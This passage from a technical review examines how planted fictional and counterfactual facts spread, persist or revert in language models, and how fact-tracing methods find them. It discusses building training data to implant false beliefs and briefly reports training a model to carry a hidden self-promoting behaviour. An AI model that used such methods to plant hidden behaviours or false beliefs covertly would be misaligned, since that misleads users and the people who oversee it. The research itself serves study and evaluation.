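The experiment used two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three false facts from Slocum and colleagues' collection. The first was a set of wrong instructions for baking cakes, such as using frozen butter. The second was that a dwarf planet called MakeMake II exists, and the third was that the results of arithmetic depend on location. Each model trained on 40,000 to 80,000 documents about one fact. The probe then scored 20 statements that the fact makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements. For example, training on the planet documents should raise a model's belief in "School curricula in 2025 have been updated in the natural sciences".

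| False fact | Statements | 3B: before, change | 8B: before, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | The fact itself | 0.27, +0.53 | 0.09, +0.38 |
| | Consequences | 0.48, +0.27 | 0.47, −0.02 |
| | Negations | 0.40, −0.06 | 0.40, −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | The fact itself | 0.94, +0.05 | 0.85, +0.09 |
| | Consequences | 0.82, +0.05 | 0.68, −0.06 |
| | Negations | 0.38, 0 | 0.29, −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | The fact itself | 0.68, +0.21 | 0.40, +0.54 |
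| | Consequences | 0.64, +0.10 | 0.44, +0.16 |
| | Negations | 0.59, −0.22 | 0.54, −0.26 |

In the 3B model, belief in the consequences rose for all three facts. In the 8B model it rose only for the arithmetic fact, even though belief in the baking fact itself went up by 0.38. The 8B model's belief in the unrelated statements also stayed mostly the same, while the 3B model's belief in some of them changed. The rise in the 3B model may therefore come partly from a general shift in belief rather than only from inference from the planted fact.

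The smaller model's changes were not coherent either. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. After the baking documents, the average probability of the consequences rose from 0.48 to 0.75, but the average for their negations fell only from 0.40 to 0.34, so the sum rose from 0.88 to 1.09.

Both models already favored the dwarf planet claim before training, with scores of 0.94 and 0.85, so it behaves more like a new fact than a counterfactual one and left little room for change. The difference between the models is worth testing in larger experiments, but three facts and 20 statements of each kind are too few to establish a general rule about model size.

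The probe also separated plainly true from plainly false statements less well after training. For the 8B model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations did not reduce the gap. Training on mathematics problems, which contained no planted falsehoods, reduced it to 0.75, so an unusual subject alone may cause some of the effect.

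### Giving fictional facts connections

ParallelEvents addresses the main weakness of fictional facts by planting whole events instead of isolated statements. It covers 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, with 24,530 entities. Most of the events are natural disasters, including ten pairs in which one causes the other, such as a typhoon and the floods that follow. The rest include a football World Cup, two American sports seasons, a British general election in two versions, newly incorporated cities, a film and a global economic crisis.

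To build an event, Zheng and colleagues took the Wikidata entries for real events of the same type and asked a language model to write a new one with the same structure. They kept anything already known about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Each event is a network of three kinds of fact: attributes (Typhoon Kael has winds of 130 knots), relations (it strikes Japan) and causes (it leads to floods in Okinawa).

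Two annotators then checked the events, which took about 350 hours altogether. A storm's severity had to match its wind speed, a tournament's results had to fit its bracket, and no two disasters could share a place and time. The team discarded and regenerated 26.67 per cent of the events and manually corrected about 35 per cent of the entities in those they accepted. They can move the dates forward, so the events can still be used once 2030 arrives.

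The questions cover single facts, chains of about three facts on average, and consequences that the documents leave unstated, such as the effect of a disaster on the economy. The researchers planted 542 facts in Llama 3.1 8B using their own training method, which combines news articles with pairs of better and worse answers. The model got 87.5 per cent of the single-fact questions right, 44.2 per cent of the chains and 84.3 per cent of the consequences. The last score is easier to reach than it looks, because an answer counts if it names one relevant effect and the right direction of change, and a model may be able to answer a question about a planted typhoon from what it learned about other typhoons.

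Direct weight editing did poorly on the same facts. ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a fourth method scored between 1.5 and 9.2 per cent overall, and their outputs were often incoherent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these methods change associations a model already has, and that a model has none to change for an entity it has never seen.

The drawback of these connections is that many of the planted facts are new facts about known entities, since half of the World Cup players are real people and the events involve real countries and parties. An experimenter who wants purely fictional subjects can still give them connections by planting several facts about each, or by choosing answers that the model knows. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* takes the first approach, giving each invented person a short biography that later questions can draw on.

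### Telling real things from invented ones

If documents persuade a model that one invented company exists, it may become readier to accept others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They ask a model "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

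Separation is the average of p(e) over real entities minus the average over invented ones. The invented entities are unrelated to the planted documents, because a model that has learned a fictional fact should treat the fact's subject as real.

Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to Qwen3-8B. They paired 24 invented entities with real ones of the same type, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The original model's separation was 0.938. They trained 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact, and the average separation fell to 0.620. Belief in the real entities rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963, but belief in the invented ones rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For famous fiction such as Hogwarts, the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

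The average covers all 25 facts, which included contradictions of basic knowledge, plausible technical falsehoods and events after the model's training data ends, so these figures do not show that fictional facts cause the drift. Counterfactual facts may well cause some of it, since documents that support a false claim about a real subject also tend to contain invented studies, experts and institutions.

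Nutter and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect invented entities. To give Qwen3-14B a hidden behavior, such as promoting itself, they trained it on documents that featured invented companies and products. Separation fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the model gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real. Training the same model on five false facts lowered separation only from 87.3 to 67.4. The two sets of documents also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. An experiment could settle the matter by training on two versions of the same documents, one with a real subject's name and one with an invented name.

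A related problem is that Llama 3.1 8B became worse at declining unanswerable questions after training on ParallelEvents. Zheng and colleagues asked 258 questions that no model could answer, for instance about other events in the 2030s. Llama correctly declined 81 per cent of them before training and 69 per cent after training on the event data alone, although much of that data trained it to decline. Mixing in general training examples raised the figure to 83 per cent. The smaller Gemma model showed no such decline in performance.

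Experimenters can reduce reality drift in several ways. Nutter and colleagues put a tag at the start of every training document, which roughly halved the model's belief in unrelated made-up entities but also weakened the behavior they wanted to plant. They had more success training the pretrained model, before it was turned into an assistant, and then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. For the five false facts, this kept separation at 80.5 points, though the model accepted the facts less often (82 per cent against 93).

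The drift almost disappeared when the documents were planted in the pretrained model, before assistant training. That model rated unrelated made-up entities only 5 points more likely to be real than a control model did, yet it accepted the planted entities as readily as models trained the usual way.

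## Forgetting, and the return of the original answer, under further training

A model may forget a planted fact during further training. A fictional fact has no original answer, but a model that forgets a counterfactual fact may return to the original one. A single accuracy figure does not show whether this has happened. In the few experiments that recorded what replaced forgotten counterfactual facts, the model usually gave a third answer, neither planted nor original.

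### Measuring retention and reversion

Retention is the share of learned planted facts that a model still gives after further training on other text. The reversion rate is the share of lost counterfactual facts for which the model now gives the original answer:

retention = facts still given / facts learned

reversion rate = lost facts answered with the original / all lost facts

Suppose a model learns 90 of 100 counterfactual facts and, after further training, still gives the planted answer for 60 of them. For the 30 it forgot, it gives the original answer 9 times, another answer of the same type 15 times (such as Izmir for the location of Gazi University) and something unrelated 6 times. Retention is 60/90, or 67 per cent, and the reversion rate is 9/30, or 30 per cent. Reporting only the 60 per cent accuracy would group the ten facts the model never learned with the 30 it forgot. With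 only 30 forgotten facts, the reversion rate has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 17 to 48 per cent.

A model that loses a counterfactual fact will sometimes return to the original answer by guessing. In the earlier example, the untrained model gave Ankara a probability of 0.80 for Gazi University and 0.22 for the invented Durkavi University, because the name sounds Turkish. A model that loses both planted facts may therefore place both universities in Ankara. Experimenters can estimate the effect of guessing by counting how often the model returns to its first guess on lost fictional facts. If it does so for 20 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of lost counterfactual facts revert to the original answer, surviving knowledge of that answer need account for only about 10 of those 30 percentage points.

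CounterFact's usual success measure can miss forgetting, because it only checks whether the planted answer is more probable than the original one. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After they fine-tuned the model on web text, a third answer became the most probable.

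| Stage | Most probable next words |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201 |
| After the edit | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004 |
| After 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179 |
| After 1.2 epochs | Intel 0.170, Nokia 0.051, Apple 0.049 |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147, Google 0.08 |

After 1.2 epochs, the model gave Intel a higher probability than Apple, the planted answer. Microsoft, the original answer, was not in the top three, so it was still no more probable than Apple. CounterFact's measure compares the planted answer with the original, so it would probably have counted the edit as a success.

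### How long planted facts last

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an early direct test of durability, found that claims that contradict common knowledge last unusually long. Its dataset, Outlandish, includes five short passages that make such claims. One says that clouds are sheep grazing in the sky, and another that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago. Each passage has a version with the words scrambled and a mundane version that uses the same keywords in an ordinary context. For the cloud passage, the mundane version describes a farm with sheep and tomatoes. The researchers inserted the passages while fine-tuning Google's PaLM-8B and tracked whether the model still predicted the keywords.

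After training on 200 rewordings of a contradictory passage, the model retained it for another 10,000 training steps. Forgetting was fast at first and then levelled off. After only ten presentations, the model still predicted some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. It forgot the mundane and scrambled passages much sooner. False statements from CounterFact, each inserted 100 times, lasted for thousands of steps.

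This result suggests that surprise alone doesn't make a memory last, since the scrambled passages were surprising too. It does not show that counterfactual facts outlast fictional ones, because the farm passage is not a fictional fact in the sense used here. It has no invented subject and makes no claim that a model would need to learn. Five passages are also a small sample, and completing a keyword inside a familiar passage is easier than answering a question about it.

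The number of steps also makes the memory seem more durable than it was. Most runs used two examples per step, so 10,000 steps covered only 20,000 examples. Chang and colleagues, who found that each gain decayed between exposures, used up to 2,048 sequences per step in their pretraining runs. At that batch size, 20,000 sequences take about ten steps.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, compared an invented subject with a real one over a whole pretraining run. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch in copies that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, some copies saw a single passage about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington, and others saw one about a real person, Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the training text. Fifty steps later, copies that had seen a passage had a lower loss on it than copies that had not, by 0.039 for Harrington and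 0.044 for Nicol. By the end of training, the researchers could not detect either effect or any difference between the two.

For Nicol, however, the final test could reliably detect only effects of 0.079 or more, and the effect soon after the exposure was smaller than that. The passage about Nicol was also true, and after 200 steps a model knows almost nothing that a passage could contradict. The experiment is more useful as an example of careful design than as evidence about conflict.

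Facts planted by direct weight editing last less well than natural ones. Wen and Zhang edited 50 CounterFact facts and compared them with 100 natural facts that shared no subject, relation or answer with them. They then fine-tuned the models on other material, after removing any text that contained content words from the prompts or the true answers. In GPT-2 XL, the share of natural facts that the model still gave fell from 100 to about 80 per cent at the editing step and stayed there during fine-tuning. The results for Llama 3 8B, after fine-tuning on questions and answers, were similar:

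| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Natural facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of a single layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN, which uses a second network to compute the edit | 81.5% | 81.7% |

All of MALMEN's edits worked before fine-tuning, and the model then lost almost a fifth of them. Most of the loss of natural facts had already happened before fine-tuning began. This difference in starting levels makes the edits look as durable as natural facts.

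Natural facts lasted better than edited facts under further training, even though the model was more confident in the edited ones. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the probability of the planted answers above 0.99, while the true answers to the natural facts averaged about 0.41 before editing.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested far more conditions in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. How well edits survived varied widely. In one case, they used AlphaEdit to plant 1,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, in Llama 2 7B. The success rate fell from 93.23 to 50.45 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning on common-sense questions, and to 24.36 per cent after full fine-tuning. But GPT-J kept nearly all of 1,000 MEMIT edits after full fine-tuning, with the success rate falling from 99.10 to 98.74 per cent.

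A success rate can also understate how many edits are lost in fine-tuning, because some edits that failed at first start working afterwards. For example, after an edit meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model at first answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits had interfered with this one until fine-tuning removed them.

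To count the losses separately, they report an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that later fail, which equals 1 minus retention. Some of their figures are inconsistent. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, fine-tuning with DoRA (a variant of LoRA) lowered the success rate on CounterFact from 100 to 99 per cent, yet the reported flip ratio is 6.82 per cent. Every edit had worked before fine-tuning, so the flip ratio should be about 1 per cent. The two figures must come from different tests or samples.

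Whether a model retains a fact it learned from training examples can depend on what it is trained on next. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen when every fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46 per cent when the examples were varied.

The researchers then independently varied the training for one early fact and for the ten facts after it. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the early fact when the later facts were taught through repeated statements, and 44 to 48 per cent when they were taught through varied examples. How it had learned the early fact made no clear difference. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may partly explain the greater forgetting.

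False facts can even become more prominent during further training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. They then gave a Qwen model 2,048 more updates on text that didn't mention the affected countries. The number of prompts on which its answer began with the planted city rose from 121 to 146, out of 165.

### What replaces a lost fact

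Wen and Zhang sorted the answers to their 50 edited facts into four groups: the planted answer, the original answer, a related term of the same kind, and anything else. As GPT-2 XL trained on web text after ROME edits, the planted answers quickly became less probable on average and the related terms more probable, until both levelled off. The original answers stayed improbable throughout. The model usually completed the sentence fluently with the wrong company, country or instrument.

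Cheng and colleagues saw the same tendency when they examined answers by hand, although they give no counts. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Another changed the origin of an Indian television series to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered India again. They think models often fall back on a common word of a similar kind, which may or may not be the original answer.

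The outdated answer can also persist without any further training. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, trained Qwen3-4B on false CounterFact answers with LoRA. On reworded prompts, the model gave the planted answer 25.29 per cent of the time and the outdated one 9.81 per cent. It gave a different answer to the remaining 65 per cent or so, which means the outdated answer accounted for only 13 per cent of its failures. The outdated answer appeared on 6.80 per cent of prompts in zsRE and 3.57 per cent in MQuAKE.

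The researchers next trained the models on new facts from MQuAKE and checked how often the original CounterFact answers became active again:

| Model and measure | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: forgetting | 35.74% | 52.86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: original answer reactivated | 11.48% | 6.38% |
| Qwen3-4B: forgetting | 20.72% | 34.17% |
| Qwen3-4B: original answer reactivated | 17.09% | 12.68% |

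The reactivation figures are shares of all the samples tested, not just the lost facts, so they don't measure how often a lost fact reverts to the original answer. But in both models, MEMIT edits were forgotten more often and the original answer returned less often, so reversion seems more common after training than after direct weight editing.

After further training, the same updated fact can revert to the original answer in one model and change to a third answer in another. Nguyen and colleagues updated Gary Cahill's team from Chelsea to Crystal Palace and then taught the models about other players. The LoRA model's answer went back to Chelsea, but the MEMIT model's changed to Arsenal, and that of a model trained with a method that first unlearns the old answer changed to Nottingham Forest. For Danny Welbeck, all three went back to Manchester United. These are real updates to answers that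 used to be true, and they may not behave like counterfactual facts.

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, when the model lost a planted fact, it often answered with details from another one. They examined the facts for which the model failed every question after twenty rounds of repeated statements. Of its 327 wrong answers on these facts, 68.8 per cent contained something from a fact it had learned later. Most of these facts have an invented subject, such as the metal Zorvathine, so the model had no specific original answer to return to. Experimenters who plant many facts should count answers that belong to another planted fact separately, or they may mistake confusion between facts for a general tendency to guess.

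An answer that matches neither the planted claim nor the truth can also be the model's own default. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on false Facebook posts about arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in only 3 later. Of the 22 early replies, 15 changed to 133.

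The number 133 looks like a corrupted version of 183, but models trained only on neutral text often gave it too, so some of these replies may be a return to what the model would have said without the planted fact. The simplest way to check is to ask a control copy that never saw that fact. No final model gave the true figure of 24, so losing the false number did not make any of them more accurate.

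### Whether the original answer survives

Wen and Zhang conclude from the low probability of the original answers that ROME erases the old knowledge well, but other evidence suggests that ROME mostly hides it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, O'Neill and colleagues looked for a small set of edited weights that could be switched off to make a model prefer the original answer again. They report that switching off fewer than 10 per cent of the edited weights reversed more than 70 per cent of ROME and MEMIT edits that had not been used to choose the weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovered the original answers to about 80 per cent of edited facts without reversing the weight changes.

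A model can also retain traces of a planted fact that it can no longer use. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, a median of 69 per cent of the gain in the log probability of the planted statement remained for such facts. The researchers measured only one statement per fact, so this does not show that the model could still have recovered the answer to a question.

If both answers can survive, further training may determine which one the model gives. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the true capitals after the models had learned false ones. In the version where false statements had replaced the true ones, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of comparisons after 2,048 updates. Further training on text that did not restate the truth did not have this effect.

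However, the corrective training only partly restored the original state, and a test that only asks for the capital would have missed the remaining damage. The researchers also used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick each country's capital from eight cards. The corrected models scored 10.8 per cent, slightly below chance (12.5 per cent). Models that had the same corrective training but had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4 per cent. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7 per cent.

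Corrective training alone also cannot show that the original answer had survived, because a model could relearn the true capital from the new statements.

### Why the results differ

Nguyen and colleagues derive a condition under which a planted answer stays ahead of the original one. It uses the log-odds margin m from earlier, with the original answer in place of the strongest rival. Let γ be this margin once the model has learned the fact, and let Δ be the change that later training makes to the weights. Then

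m after further training ≥ γ + ∇m · Δ − (κ/2)‖Δ‖².

The term ∇m · Δ is negative if the later change pushes directly against the planted answer. The last term accounts for curvature, and κ bounds how sharply the slope of the margin can change near the trained weights.

Suppose, with invented values, that the model gives Glasgow a probability of 0.60 as the location of Gazi University and Ankara 0.05, so the margin γ is ln 12 ≈ 2.5. If a later update lowers the margin by 1.0 to first order and the curvature term is 0.5, at least 1.0 of the margin remains. An update twice as long in the same direction doubles the first-order loss and quadruples the curvature term. The bound is then 2.5 − 2.0 − 2.0 = −1.5, which no longer guarantees that Glasgow stays ahead.

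Sun and colleagues found that the weight changes from their contradictory passages were almost at right angles to those from the fine-tuning task, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, while the changes from two consecutive blocks of the same passage had a similarity of 0.88. Fine-tuning therefore did little to reverse the changes from the planted passages, which helps to explain why some planted facts last. But unrelated changes to billions of weights are usually almost at right angles, so this probably applies to many facts and can't explain why the contradictory passages outlasted the mundane ones.

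Edited facts may be fragile because they depend on a precise match between a few parts of the network. ROME makes one layer return a chosen vector for one key, and later training can change the key, the layer, or how the layers after it process the result. Wen and Zhang point out that a model learns natural facts from many different wordings, while most edits use a single wording and change only a few layers.

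Their experiments with frozen layers support this. When they fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts lasted about as well as natural ones. When they fine-tuned a window of five layers, edited facts degraded most if the window was centred on the edited layer, but the window's position made little difference to natural facts.

Cheng and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. For 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the success rate was 72 per cent after they fine-tuned only the unedited layers and 98 per cent after they fine-tuned all layers. But their main results list 61 per cent for Llama 2 and 98 per cent for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The comparison's values for 1,000 edits also match those for GPT-2 XL. If the comparison used the wrong model's results, fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed fewer edits than fine-tuning all layers, and there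 is no conflict.

The margin compares only two answers, so it cannot explain why a third so often wins. The simplified account of training used earlier for Danielle Darrieux's birthplace instead predicts a return to the original answer, Bordeaux. By the sixth step, training has lowered Bordeaux's score by about 3.2, but that score began 6.8 above the score of a town with a probability of 0.001. If later training removed only Aberdeen's advantage, Bordeaux would be the top answer again.

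ROME instead searches for a new vector that makes the planted answer almost certain. In the Windows Mobile example, this lowered the probability of Microsoft from 0.258 to below 0.001. As later training distorts the new vector, it may still encode that the answer is a technology company but not which one, and Intel can then overtake both Apple and Microsoft. This is only a possible explanation, but it fits the lower rate of reactivated answers that Nguyen and colleagues found with MEMIT.

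### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies compares how well a model retains matched fictional and counterfactual facts that it learned in the same way. An experimenter could use 300 counterfactual facts, such as "Gazi University is in Glasgow", and 300 fictional ones, such as "Durkavi University is in Glasgow", with answers, priors and documents matched as before. A separate copy of the model would train on each set until the planted answers in both sets had the same average margin over their strongest rival answers. If both copies instead trained for the same number of steps, one copy might learn the counterfactual facts less firmly than the other learned the fictional ones, which could make the counterfactual facts seem easier to forget.

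Each trained model would then continue in three ways, with equal amounts of text:

| Further text | Gazi University | Durkavi University |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No mention | No mention |
| Neutral plus documents that say Ankara | Restates the true fact | Gives a new invented answer |
| Neutral plus documents that say Izmir | Gives a new false answer | Gives a new invented answer |

Training on the neutral text would show whether a planted fact is easier to lose because it conflicts with the model's original answer. If the model retains the planted facts about both universities equally well after that training, but answers Ankara again for Gazi University after training on documents that restate the truth, then counterfactual facts are at risk mainly from what the later text contains.

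The documents about Izmir let the experimenter distinguish the return of the original answer from ordinary learning. Suppose a model needs ten documents to learn to answer that Gazi University is in Izmir, but only three to go back to answering Ankara. Some of that difference could come from the Turkish name, so the experimenter would subtract the corresponding difference for Durkavi University. Any remaining advantage for Ankara is evidence that the original knowledge survived the planting.

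The test questions should be open-ended, and some should require the model to use the fact. Graders who don't know which text a model trained on would sort each answer as planted, original, related, unrelated or belonging to another planted fact. Forgetting is fastest at first, so the tests should be more frequent early on. If the model loses 100 of 300 counterfactual facts and returns to the original answer for 30 of those 100, the reversion rate is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

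The number of restatements should vary as well, because ordinary text restates some facts much more often than others. A model that learned to place the United Kingdom in Oceania would soon encounter the correct continent again in further pretraining, but it might never encounter another document about the headquarters of Gazi University.

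## What each kind does to a fact-tracing test

Fact tracing is the search for the training documents that taught a model a fact. When researchers plant the fact themselves, they know which documents contain it and can check the result. Methods that use a model's gradients have done far better on some planted facts than on natural ones. But the tests also differed in their wording, names and candidate documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of fact.

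### How researchers score a test

A tracing method takes a query, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow", and gives each candidate training document a score. Researchers then check how near the top the method ranks the true proponents, the documents that support the fact. The mean reciprocal rank is

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank(q),

where Q is the set of queries, the sum runs over every query q in it, and rank(q) is the position of the highest-ranked proponent. If the first proponents for three queries are in positions 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53. Some papers multiply it by 100.

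Recall at k is usually the share of a fact's proponents that appear among the top k documents. It can be low even for an excellent method. In one test described below, a method put a proponent first for every query but had a recall at 10 of 8 per cent, because each fact had far more than ten proponents. Some papers instead count a query as a success if any valid document is in the top k, so recall figures from different papers are often not comparable.

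The usual baseline, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, without using the model. Akyürek and colleagues used a version that multiplies the weight of each shared word by ln((N + 1)/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a million documents, this factor is 9.7 for an invented name that occurs in 60 of them and 2.3 for a word that occurs in 100,000. A fictional fact with a distinctive name is therefore easy to trace by word matching, unless the name appears in a different form in the query than in the documents.

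### Why saturation hides proponents

Gradient methods estimate how much a document changed the model's answer. A small training step on document d moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, ∇L(d). This lowers the loss on query q roughly in proportion to

s(d, q) = ∇L(q) · ∇L(d).

If the model already knows the fact, both gradients are close to zero and the score has almost nothing to detect. This is saturation. The size of the effect follows from the gradient on the answer scores in the earlier log-odds example. When the document and the query have the same answer t, and only the answer scores count, the formula becomes

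s = (1 − pₜ)² + Σ pᵢ²,

where the sum covers all the other answers. The table applies it to the two universities, using the illustrative priors from before and counting only the strongest rival answer.

| Fact in the query | Probability of its answer | Probability of the strongest rival | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural fact that the model knows well | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Durkavi University is in Glasgow, before planting | 0.0012 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
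| Gazi University is in Glasgow, before planting | 0.001 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Either planted fact, once learned | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Both kinds of planted fact therefore start with a strong signal. The signal is slightly stronger for counterfactual facts because training also has to reduce the model's confidence in the original answer. Both kinds lose the signal once the model has memorised them, so Akyürek and colleagues added up scores from three checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, to capture it before it disappeared.

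They also divided each gradient by its length, so that documents with large gradients would not dominate the ranking. For a single answer, this would cancel the shrinkage in the table, but a document's gradient combines the gradients of many words. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that each word's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. An answer predicted with probability 0.99 has a factor of 0.01, while a surprising word elsewhere in the document, with probability 0.05, has a factor of 0.95. Rescaling the whole gradient does not change that ratio, so the surprising word can still outweigh the answer.

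Natural facts raise a further problem, because a document can state a fact without having taught it to the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced 5,415 real facts in a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25 was better than their gradient method at finding sentences that stated the fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on a sentence known to state the fact, the probability of the answer rose by an average of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 points for sentences their method chose. Their method also found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts, those whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 10,000 training passages. They suggest saturation as one reason, along with faulty queries such as "City is located in the following country".

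### Real and invented facts in FTRACE

Akyürek and colleagues built one test set of real facts and one of fictional facts, and the idea that novelty helps gradient methods comes from their results. The real set, FTRACE-TREx, consists of Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. The researchers hid the subject or the answer in each sentence and fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model, to fill it in. The model had already seen all of Wikipedia in pretraining, so to limit saturation they scored only queries whose answer was missing from the model's top three before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards.

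FTRACE-Synth, the fictional set mentioned earlier, randomly joins 5,000 numbered entities using 37 relations. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" and "IV-entity", and each relation has two wordings. The model answered none of the set's queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81 per cent afterwards.

| Method | MRR × 100, real facts | MRR × 100, numbered entities |
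|---|---|---|
| Choosing any document with the same answer | 14.50 | 36.47 |
| BM25 | 77.55 | 87.69 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 64.29 | 99.58 |
| Gradient similarity, fine-tuned model | 48.56 | 100 |

The gradient method gained more than 51 points and overtook BM25. Novelty cannot explain the whole gain, because every method in the table did better on the numbered entities. Similarity of representations gained 35 points, although it uses no gradients and so cannot suffer from vanishing gradients. Even choosing documents by their answer alone worked better, which suggests that the fictional test was easier in general.

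The fictional and real facts also differ in ways other than novelty. The fictional documents are short templates that state two facts each, while the real ones are encyclopedia sentences that contain other material. A model can also infer some real facts from others or learn them from similar sentences in pretraining, but it can't do this with the fictional facts because their links are random.

The varied names were meant to handicap BM25, but they only partly did. A query about "entity-3300" shares no name with a document about "MMMCCC-entity", yet each fact has dozens of proponents, and some use the same form as the query. BM25 can get a high MRR by ranking just one of those first. However, only 52 per cent of its top ten documents were proponents, compared with 99.5 per cent for the gradient method.

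The perfect score is also an upper bound. Scoring every document would have taken too much compute, so the researchers gave the gradient method a short list for each query. It contained all the true proponents, BM25's top 100 documents, 100 documents with the same answer and 100 random ones. A short list can inflate a method's score. When Chang and colleagues tested a gradient method called TRAK on real facts with a similar list, its MRR was 0.401, but its MRR fell to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. BM25's results in FTRACE are exact, because a document outside its top 100 could not have ranked higher.

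Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with saturation as the main obstacle. If it were, tracing should work best with checkpoints from the stage in which the model learned the fact, but checkpoints from the other stage did better in both groups. For facts learned in fine-tuning, the MRR was 48.56 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 62.38 with pretraining ones. For facts learned in pretraining, it was 64.18 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 54.45 with pretraining ones. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups of facts, since those learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many proponents, but that difference doesn't affect a comparison of checkpoints within one group.

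### Fictional facts that gradient methods miss

Yu and colleagues changed one property of a fictional test at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented facts, in two versions of the task. In one, an invented function always returns the same value. In the other, an invented rule determines which queue a type of object goes to, for example based on whether a vehicle has stalled. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and the test queries used a format not found in any of them.

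No pretraining text contained these facts, yet most gradient methods did badly. The researchers measured recall at N, where N is the number of documents per fact. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. Recall for EK-FAC, which corrects for the curvature of the loss, fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and no other gradient method reached 0.35. Adding documents that copied the query format but were about other functions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the rule task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the attributes in the rules are distinctive words.

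A fictional fact can therefore favor either the gradient method or BM25. The gradient method did better on FTRACE-Synth, which gave every entity four names, while BM25 did better on Yu and colleagues' functions, which kept one name each.

The gradient methods did poorly partly because of saturation at the end of training. Yu and colleagues computed the gradients with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the usual loss, −ln p. This removes the factor 1 − p, so words that the model predicts confidently count again. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens rather than all of them. With 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01, the same as random guessing. The new loss alone raised recall to 0.35, token selection alone raised it to 0.30, and the two together raised it to 1.00.

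The new loss also helped with real facts. On FTRACE-TREx, the researchers removed the documents each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The removals had up to 4.9 times as much effect with the new loss as without it. Some of the poor results on natural facts may therefore come from how researchers compute gradients rather than from the facts themselves.

### Counterfactual facts in DATE-LM

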